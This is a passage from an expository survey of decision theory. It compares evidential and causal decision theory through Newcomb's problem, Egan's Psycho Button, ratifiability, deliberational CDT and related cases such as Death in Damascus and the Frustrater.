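But Schwarz objects that this amounts to judging a choice by its expected payoff conditional on making it, which is already EDT. He would compare only people who face the same box contents, and among them two-boxers always do better. He admits that he can't defend this comparison without assuming CDT, but he thinks Ahmed's comparison likewise assumes EDT, and that seems right. Ahmed's argument shows why one-boxing is attractive, but it doesn't give a causal theorist an independent reason to abandon CDT.

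### Betting on the Past

Ahmed therefore also needs cases outside Newcomb's problem where CDT's advice looks bad. In Betting on the Past, Alice is confident that her choice is both free and determined by earlier events. She must take one of two bets on P, the proposition that the past state of the world was such as to cause her to take Bet 2.

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | wins $10 | loses $1 |
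| Bet 2 | wins $1 | loses $10 |

Alice can't influence the past, and Bet 1 is $9 better whether P is true or false, so CDT recommends it. But if she takes Bet 1, the past didn't cause her to take Bet 2, so P is false and she loses $1. If she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1, so EDT recommends Bet 2. Ahmed thinks this recommendation is plainly right.

Jeffrey's test, taken literally, wouldn't change EDT's advice. If Alice decided on Bet 2 but slipped and took Bet 1, P would be false and she would lose $1 rather than win $1, so Bet 2 is ratifiable. If she decided on Bet 1, a slip into Bet 2 would mean that P was true and she won $1 rather than losing $1, so Bet 1 is not ratifiable. Her decision doesn't screen off her act from P, because P concerns the act itself. Skyrms's definition reverses these results. Supposing that Alice takes Bet 2, P is true and Bet 1 would have won $10, so Bet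 2 fails, while Bet 1 passes because Bet 2 would have lost $10. Anyone who shares Ahmed's judgement about Alice therefore has a reason to avoid Skyrms's repair, but not Jeffrey's original test.

A causal theorist can insist on Bet 1, using Weirich's reply that taking it does indicate that P is false, but if P is false, Alice would have lost even more on Bet 2. This is the two-boxer's reasoning again, and it seems harder to accept here because Alice knows she can't win the $10 prize. Kment concedes more to Ahmed in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, holding that Ahmed's examples support EDT but that Newcomb cases support CDT, and proposes a new theory to handle both. If such a theory works, Ahmed can't argue from Bet 2 to one-boxing simply by pointing out how similar the cases are.

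Ahmed also attacks the principle that you shouldn't choose an act if you know some alternative would have left you better off. He argues that anyone who accepts this for single choices should accept it for sequences too. In his Newcomb-Insurance problem, the transparent box is empty and the opaque box holds $100 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. You choose your boxes and then bet on whether the prediction was right, before learning what it was. Betting that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and betting that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25. A follower of CDT may take both boxes and bet that the prediction was right, which yields $25 in total whatever the predictor foresaw. Taking one box and betting that the prediction was wrong would have yielded $75.

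Weirich replies that you control each choice directly but the sequence only indirectly, so a principle for choices needn't extend to sequences. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes it harder for causal theorists to criticise EDT for losing money over several steps.

### Cases where evidentialists do worse

Wells offers a criticism of that kind. He grants that comparing people's winnings can be good evidence about who chooses well, provided they had the same opportunities. His Newcomb Coin Toss is supposed to meet this condition.

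A fair coin determines whether a box contains a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. You can take the box for free or pointlessly pay $3,000 for it. A predictor has forecast which you'll do. The predictor turns a light on if the box holds the cheque and the forecast was that you'd take it for free, and leaves the light off if the box holds the bill and the forecast was that you'd pay. Otherwise the predictor tosses another coin to set the light. You may look at the light before choosing, or pay $2,000 not to look.

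Suppose the predictor is never wrong. If the light is on and you pay for the box, it must hold the cheque, so you are certain to gain $3,000. If you take it for free, you have only a two-in-three chance of the cheque and gain about $2,667 on average. If the light is off and you pay, you have a one-in-three chance of the cheque and lose about $3,667 on average. If you take the box for free, you are certain to lose $4,000. So under EDT you should pay for the box whether the light is on or off.

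An evidentialist can foresee this. Before looking, she expects to lose $2,000 on average if she pays for the box and to gain $1,000 if she takes it for free. So she pays $2,000 not to look, takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free anyway and gains $1,000 on average.

She could avoid the loss if she could commit in advance to taking the box for free. Wells replies that followers of CDT may be equally unable to commit and still do better. Jeffrey's test would also help. If her decision screens off her act, then whatever she has decided and whatever the light shows, taking the box for free looks $3,000 better than paying for it, so she would have no reason to avoid looking. This is probably the clearest case where an evidentialist would make money by adopting the test.

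Ahmed replies to Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He denies that Wells's example shows evidentialists doing worse than followers of CDT with the same opportunities. He distinguishes four decision problems that the example could describe, and argues that evidentialists do at least as well as followers of CDT in each, though usually with better opportunities. He also gives his own case in which followers of CDT have the same opportunities as evidentialists and end up poorer.

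Weatherson reports that Ahmed objects to Wells's comparison partly because the two people aren't in equivalent situations at the first stage. One expects to follow EDT later and the other expects to follow CDT, so they have different evidence about what will happen. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with this objection, although they reject EDT. Weatherson disagrees with Ahmed because one-boxers and two-boxers also have different beliefs about what is in front of them, so if such a difference makes Wells's comparison unfair, it makes Ahmed's own comparison unfair too.

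Weatherson avoids the dispute with a different game. You see how a fair coin lands, but a demon doesn't. You then say "Up" or "Down". The demon, who has reliably predicted your strategy, tries to guess how the coin landed. If it landed heads, Up is better on any theory. If it landed tails, Up is worth 34 if the demon predicted Up and 40 if it predicted Down, while Down is worth 22 and 44 in the same two cases.

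On tails, EDT recommends Down, because 44 is more than 34. But this choice reveals to the demon how the coin landed, and the evidentialist averages 42 over the whole game. A version of CDT due to J. Dmitri Gallow recommends Up instead, because 34 + 40 is more than 22 + 44. Someone who always says Up reveals nothing about the coin, so the demon has to guess, and sometimes it guesses tails when the coin landed heads. That outcome is worth 400 and raises the average to 127. Jeffrey's test wouldn't help an evidentialist here, because Up and Down are both ratifiable on tails and Down has the higher news value.

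Weatherson uses this to object to Ahmed's use of winnings as evidence, not to refute EDT. If the prize of 400 were instead positive but less than 60, followers of EDT would have the higher average, though each theory's recommendations would stay the same. So which theory's followers make more money depends on a number that is irrelevant to the choice on which the theories differ. The objection seems strong, but Ahmed can still defend one-boxing directly, as the choice with the best prospects given what you know.

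### Paying for better news

Isaacs and Levinstein think Newcomb's problem is a poor case for Lewis's charge that EDT manages the news, since other theories also recommend one-boxing, for different reasons. They offer a case that they think proves the charge. John's captors toss a fair coin. They'll release him on heads and torture him on tails. Over two rounds he sees coloured lights, which are 90% likely to be green on heads and 90% likely to be red on tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to make sure that any later light is red too. His captors erase his memory between rounds, and he is certain that he'll decide the same way each time he sees red. He now sees a red light.

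If John doesn't pay, his credence that they'll torture him is 0.9. If he does pay, he may be in the second round, seeing a red light that is uninformative because he paid for it in the first. In a version where the lights also vary in brightness, so that no two rounds look alike, Isaacs and Levinstein calculate that his credence in torture given that he pays is about 0.867. A small drop in the chance of torture matters far more to him than $1, so under EDT he should pay. But people who pay only see more red lights, and are tortured exactly as often as people who don't.

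Comparing winnings doesn't help EDT here, and neither does the tickle defence, because the correlation depends on what John does in the other round, not on a desire he could notice beforehand. Isaacs and Levinstein report that Ahmed, in a 2021 book, favours limiting the ostrich's mistake to manipulating your beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes you think everything is fine. They agree that EDT doesn't recommend this. But John's payment seems foolish whether or not it counts as the ostrich's mistake, and an evidentialist who defends it has to say that $1 is a fair price for better news about a coin that has already landed.

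In a footnote, Isaacs and Levinstein remark that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change the verdict. If John has decided to pay and can already infer from that decision what he does in both rounds, handing over the dollar gives him no further evidence. Keeping it then looks better, so paying isn't ratifiable. Isaacs and Levinstein don't recommend this repair, mainly because ratifiability requirements sometimes forbid every available act, an objection for which they cite Egan.

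## Egan's cases, Ahmed's three-button argument and the replies

In *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (2007), Andy Egan describes cases where CDT seems to recommend an act that you would regret as soon as you had decided on it. He considers adding a ratifiability condition to CDT and concludes that it wouldn't solve the problem. Jeffrey added his condition to EDT instead, but the two versions run into many of the same difficulties.

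### Psycho Button

In Egan's best-known case, you can press a button that kills all psychopaths. You'd like a world without psychopaths, but you'd much rather live alongside them than die. You're confident that you aren't a psychopath, and also that only a psychopath would press the button. Schwarz, in *CDT for reflective agents (EDC, ch.3)*, gives the case these payoffs:

| | You are a psychopath | You aren't |
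|---|---|---|
| Press the button (A) | −90 | 10 |
| Do nothing (Z) | 0 | 0 |

Suppose you are 95% likely to be a psychopath given that you press and 5% likely given that you don't. Pressing has a V of 0.95 × −90 + 0.05 × 10 = −85 and doing nothing has a V of 0, so unamended EDT recommends not pressing. But if you start out almost certain that you won't press, your credence that you're a psychopath is only about 5%, and pressing has a U of about 5, so CDT recommends pressing when applied to your initial credences.

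Most people find this advice crazy. *Egan and Agents* reports informal polls in which philosophers untrained in decision theory strongly agreed with Egan that you shouldn't press. *On an alleged counter-example to causal decision theory* replies that Egan criticises CDT's advice using a different description of the situation from the one the advice was based on. The paper still accepts that CDT can recommend unratifiable acts, and that this is a problem for anyone who has to form an intention and then keep it.

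Neither option is ratifiable. On the supposition that you have decided to press, you're probably a psychopath, and doing nothing looks better (0 against −85). On the supposition that you have decided to do nothing, you probably aren't one, and pressing looks better (5 against 0). These figures hold for Skyrms's definition, and for Jeffrey's if decisions screen off acts.

A rule that permits only ratifiable acts would therefore forbid both options. Egan rejects this rule because doing nothing seems perfectly rational, and a theory of rational choice should imply that it is. Lexical ratificationism does better because it selects a ratifiable act if there is one and otherwise the act with the highest news value, which here is doing nothing.

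### The three-option case

Egan rejects the lexical rule as well, because of a case that he credits to Anil Gupta, the Three-Option Smoking Lesion. You can smoke cigars, smoke cigarettes or not smoke. People who choose cigars tend to have a condition that makes cigarettes better for them than cigars, and not smoking much worse than either. People who choose cigarettes tend to have a condition that makes cigars better for them, and again not smoking is much worse. Non-smokers tend to have neither condition and are best off as they are. These invented payoffs fit the story:

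| | Cigar smokers' condition | Cigarette smokers' condition | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cigars | 8 | 10 | 0 |
| Cigarettes | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| No smoking | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For simplicity, suppose your choice shows for certain which column you're in. Cigars then fail the test, because cigarettes would have been better by 10 to 8, and cigarettes fail for the same reason. Not smoking passes by 1 to 0, so the lexical rule recommends it. But its news value is only 1, compared with 8 for either kind of smoking. You may not know whether to pick cigars or cigarettes, but not smoking looks like the one choice you should rule out. Egan concludes that the case defeats every form of ratificationism.

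The blog post *Problems for Decision Theories* (2008) gives reasons to doubt this. If an early leaning towards cigars were evidence of the condition, you could notice the leaning and switch to cigarettes. So the evidence must come only from your final decision. But then, if you decide not to smoke because of ratificationism, you very probably have neither condition, and not smoking is best for you. The post reports Egan's reply that we should also be able to use a decision theory to judge when to criticise other people. It would be bizarre to tell a cigar smoker that she should have abstained when abstaining would probably have harmed her.

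Egan's answer seems fair if you want one theory for both purposes. The rejoinder also helps Jeffrey's side less than it helps a causalist. An evidentialist who adopts the lexical rule gives up a news value of 8 for one of 1, and she can't say, as a two-boxer can, that her choice is better in every state.

Johan Gustafsson replied to Egan in 2011 with a new version of ratificationism, intended to give the intuitive answer in Smoking Lesion, Psycho Button and the three-option case. In *Decision problems without equilibria*, Schwarz sketches a repair of this general kind, though only as a suggestion and for a different case. It tests groups of options as well as single ones. In the three-option case, assume only that you'll smoke something, with cigars and cigarettes equally likely. Each is then worth 9 and not smoking is worth 0, so "smoke something" passes as a group. The only other option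 that passes is not smoking, which is worse, so you should restrict your choice to the two kinds of smoking.

### The three buttons

Although Ahmed is an evidentialist, he defends CDT against Egan. *Smokers and psychos* (2010) argues that if Newcomb's problem doesn't refute CDT, Egan's cases don't either. *Push the Button* (2012) ends, "I conclude that CDT stands." This defence fits his larger purpose because his book attacks causal theories of choice by attacking CDT. He wants to show that causalists can't avoid this attack by switching to a repaired version that advises against pushing the button.

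Ahmed's argument adds a button B, which also kills all psychopaths. Pressing it carries a small fee but is no evidence that you're a psychopath. With a fee of 1, B is worth −91 if you are a psychopath and 9 if you aren't. You face three separate choices, each time starting out confident that you aren't a psychopath.

Everyone can agree on choosing B over Z. Your credence that you're a psychopath stays at 5%, so B is worth 0.05 × −91 + 0.95 × 9 = 4. CDT recommends A over B because A has the same effects without the fee, which makes it better by 1 whether or not you're a psychopath. If you prefer A to B and B to Z, and your preferences are transitive, you must prefer A to Z. But the choice between A and Z is the choice in Psycho Button. A causalist who wants to leave the button alone must therefore give up one of these preferences or transitivity, which Ahmed considers untenable.

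Ahmed aims this argument at repairs of CDT, but applying it to lexically ratificationist EDT gives a similar result:

| Options | Ratifiable | Lexically ratificationist EDT | Unamended EDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A only | A | B |
| B or Z | B only | B | B |
| A or Z | neither | Z | Z |

The amended theory prefers A to B, B to Z and Z to A. When all three options are available, none is ratifiable and the theory picks B because it has the highest news value, but if Z is removed, the theory picks A. Jeffrey's stricter test avoids the cycle only because it eliminates both A and Z when they are the only options. Unamended EDT assigns values of 4 to B, 0 to Z and −85 to A in all these choices, so it always ranks them in that order.

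The cycle doesn't depend on the details of ratifiability. It arises for any theory that recommends A over B, as two-boxers would, but gives Egan's verdict on Psycho Button and the verdict everyone accepts on B and Z. *Egan and Agents*, for example, proposes an evidential theory that uses equal made-up probabilities where news value would mislead you, as in Newcomb's problem, and ordinary news value elsewhere. That theory also seems to rank A above B, B above Z and Z above A.

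A causalist will complain, as about one-boxing, that unamended EDT keeps its ranking consistent only by wasting money. If you must press one of the buttons, the psychopaths die either way, and choosing B means paying the fee only for better news about yourself. The example is also stranger than it looks. Schwarz asks why reluctance to pay a fee would indicate psychopathy, and finds that the story makes sense only if psychopaths tend to follow CDT. That makes it hard to trust any strong intuition about A and B, though Ahmed can say that an evidentialist doesn't need one, because the choice between them is Newcomb's problem in another form.

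Noonan, in *Two Boxing Is Not the Rational Option*, accepts Ahmed's claim that two-boxing and pressing are each rational only if the other is, but he thinks both are irrational. He uses another of Egan's cases, Newcomb's Firebomb. The opaque box certainly holds a million dollars, along with a bomb. Taking the $1,000 box as well will set off the bomb if a near-infallible predictor foresaw that you would take it. Noonan adds an alternative box with $900, which plays the role of B, and argues that a two-boxer is committed to burning the million.

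Noonan also points out that taking the $1,000 box is better in every state of Newcomb's problem but not of the Firebomb, where it is far worse if the trigger is set. Noonan concludes that the usual justification for two-boxing doesn't extend to Egan's cases. But a causalist could use the same difference to deny that the two choices must be either both rational or both irrational.

### Does the value of pressing depend on the other options?

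Weirich replies to Ahmed that preferences must be transitive only while the grounds for them stay the same, and that changing the options can change the grounds. The comparison of B with Z shows how this might happen. When these are your only options, B is worth 4. But if A is also available and you become convinced that you'll press it, you're now 95% confident that you're a psychopath, and B is worth 0.95 × −91 + 0.05 × 9 = −86, far worse than doing nothing. Noonan rejects a similar point because he thinks an argument for preferring B to Z can't disappear just because you have considered a further option or expect to choose it.

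Schwarz explains more fully why the value of A changes. If your choice is between A and B, CDT recommends pressing A. Knowing this, you become confident that you'll press A and that you're a psychopath, so you expect about −90. You still choose A because B would be worse. In Psycho Button, you can't remain confident that you'll press, because if you were, doing nothing would look much better. Schwarz takes pressing to be a perfect sign of psychopathy, so your credence that you're a psychopath equals your credence that you'll press. When both are 10%, A is worth 0.1 × −90 + 0.9 × 10 = 0, the same as doing nothing, and he says you should end up undecided there.

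So A is worth −90 in one problem and 0 in the other, and Ahmed can't combine the preferences by transitivity. Schwarz says that when all three options are available, you should be 90% inclined towards Z and 10% towards A. This seems a good answer to the argument from transitivity. Ahmed can stipulate that you begin each choice confident that you aren't a psychopath, but not that you stay confident as you become sure that you'll do what only a psychopath would do. This problem doesn't arise for an evidentialist, because the V of an act doesn't depend on how likely you think you are to perform it.

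### Deliberational causal decision theory

Schwarz's answer builds on work by Frank Arntzenius, who argued in 2008 that a follower of CDT should take account of what she learns from her own deliberation. Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren't so easily frustrated*, describes the process. You calculate U for each option, become more confident that you'll take the one with the highest U, and revise your credences about the world accordingly. You repeat these steps until nothing changes.

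With the original figures of 95% and 5%, if you start out 50% confident that you'll press, your credence that you're a psychopath is also 50%. U is then −40 for pressing, so you become less confident that you'll press. If your confidence fell to zero, U would be 5 for pressing and your confidence would start to rise again. You settle at about 5.6% confidence that you'll press. Your credence that you're a psychopath is then 10%, as in Schwarz's version, and both options are worth 0.

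Ahmed objects that something must have gone wrong with your agency if you are fairly confident that you'll do nothing, yet perfectly indifferent between doing nothing and pressing. Schwarz compares this to choosing between two equally good stacks of hay. Once you have settled on one stack, you can be confident that you'll take it even though you still think the other is just as good. But the comparison is limited, because settling on doing nothing makes pressing look better by 5, and settling on a stack has no such effect on the other.

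Schwarz also answers that an unstable problem may reduce your agency. You control whether you are decided, but if you're undecided, some process below conscious reasoning selects the act. This removes the puzzle about confidence, but it means accepting that an ideally rational person can't simply decide to leave the button alone.

Joyce defends a related view in his 2012 paper. As Weirich reports, Joyce distinguishes evaluating an act from choosing it. U measures how good an act looks by your present beliefs, but you shouldn't act on that evaluation until you have taken in the evidence that deliberation provides. So under CDT you needn't press just because pressing has the higher U at the start. Joyce returned to stability in a 2018 chapter, partly to defend CDT against criticisms in Ahmed's book.

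On these views, CDT doesn't recommend pressing, but it still permits it when the two options are equally good, even though a person who presses is probably about to die. This falls short of what Egan wanted, and someone who thinks pressing is plainly irrational will still prefer unamended EDT's answer.

Deliberation also doesn't generally bring the two theories together in unstable problems. *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) examines Huttegger's model, in which followers of EDT come to favour two-boxing as they reflect. It finds that extending the agreement to unstable problems requires more questionable assumptions than Newcomb's problem does.

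### Causal ratificationism since 2020

Some causalists have tried to rank unratifiable acts. David James Barnett proposes that ratifiability comes in degrees. On one simple measure, if you suppose you have decided to press the button in Psycho Button, pressing falls short of doing nothing by 85. If you suppose you have decided to do nothing, doing nothing falls short of pressing by only 5, so you should do nothing. Gallow (2020), in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*, reaches the same verdict with a theory that considers only news about whether your act makes things better or worse than the alternatives would. Both approaches also seem to prefer A to B and B to Z, so they need a reply to Ahmed's argument like Weirich's.

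A ratifiability condition can also help CDT with free evidence. In a case adapted from Patrick Maher, a psychologist predicts whether you'll look inside a white box. If he predicts you'll look, he leaves a coin heads up in a black box; otherwise he leaves it tails up. You may then bet that the coin is heads, gaining 1 if you win and losing 2 if you lose. Suppose he is right 90% of the time and you start 50% confident of heads.

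If you look, you'll become 90% confident of heads and will bet. By your present credences that bet is worth −0.5, so under CDT you shouldn't look. But on the supposition that you look, the bet is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × −2 = 0.7, and looking is ratifiable. The reason is fairly general, since once you suppose that you'll gather the evidence, you can expect it to improve your later choice, or at least not to make it worse. Causal ratificationism therefore permits looking but doesn't require it here, because not looking is ratifiable too.

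Other cases are harder for ratificationists. In Death in Damascus, introduced by Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Death has predicted whether you'll be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow and will be waiting there. Whichever city you choose, the other looks safer, so neither choice is ratifiable. Deliberational CDT usually says that you should be undecided, with each city equally likely. But Schwarz considers a version in which Death can also foresee how your indecision will end. Remaining undecided then means certain death, while by your current credences either city would give you a 50% chance of survival, so even indecision is unstable.

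Schwarz isn't sure about this. You might face a real dilemma in which every act is forbidden, or decision theory might have no advice to give. He is tempted to say that you should pick a city and take the 40% chance of survival if Death always foresees how indecision ends but predicts firm decisions only 60% of the time, which would mean permitting an unratifiable act.

He then adds an option that is ratifiable but looks terrible. The god Dionysos replaces Death. If he correctly predicts that you'll be in Aleppo or Damascus, he will subject you to a mildly unpleasant orgy. You can also go to Homs, where another god will torture you. If Dionysos predicted Homs, he will release a deadly gas in the other two cities.

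| | Predicted Aleppo | Predicted Damascus | Predicted Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Going to Homs is the only ratifiable act, because if you decide on it, the gas is probably waiting everywhere else. Schwarz can imagine defending this choice as two-boxers defend theirs, by saying that Dionysos has already arranged things badly for rational people, but he also thinks that going to Homs looks crazy. In a comment on his post, Gallow recommends Aleppo or Damascus, because going to either makes things 9 better than going to Homs would, whereas going to Homs makes things only 5 better. If the gas were worth −30 instead of −25, the advantage of going to Homs would rise from 5 to 10 and Gallow would choose Homs. Unamended EDT recommends Aleppo or Damascus whether the gas is worth −25 or −30, provided Dionysos is reliable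 enough.

Jack Spencer and Ian Wells argue that CDT also goes wrong when an unstable problem includes a safe option. In their case, the Frustrater, you may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If a reliable predictor foresaw that you'd take one of the boxes, he put $100 in the other. If he foresaw that you'd take the envelope, he put $50 in each box. Spencer and Wells think you should take the envelope. But the boxes hold $100 between them, so whatever your credences, at least one has an expected value of $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. Deliberation doesn't help, since leaning towards the envelope only makes the boxes look better. None of the three options is ratifiable, so the lexical rule decides by news value and picks the envelope, as unamended EDT does.

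Solomon argues that the envelope appeals to us because we are averse to risk, which causes trouble for many theories besides CDT. He uses a version of CDT that gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. Suppose you square these chances, and are 50% confident that the predictor foresaw the envelope and 25% confident that he foresaw each box. You then have a 75% chance of at least $50 from either box and a 25% chance of another $50. Each box is worth 50 × 0.75² + 50 × 0.25² = 31.25, less than the 40 for the envelope. But if you're sure enough that he foresaw the envelope, the boxes become more attractive than the envelope. A risk-averse causalist may therefore take the envelope but needn't always do so. Solomon accepts this because he thinks a stronger verdict would depend on the evidential reasoning that causalists reject.
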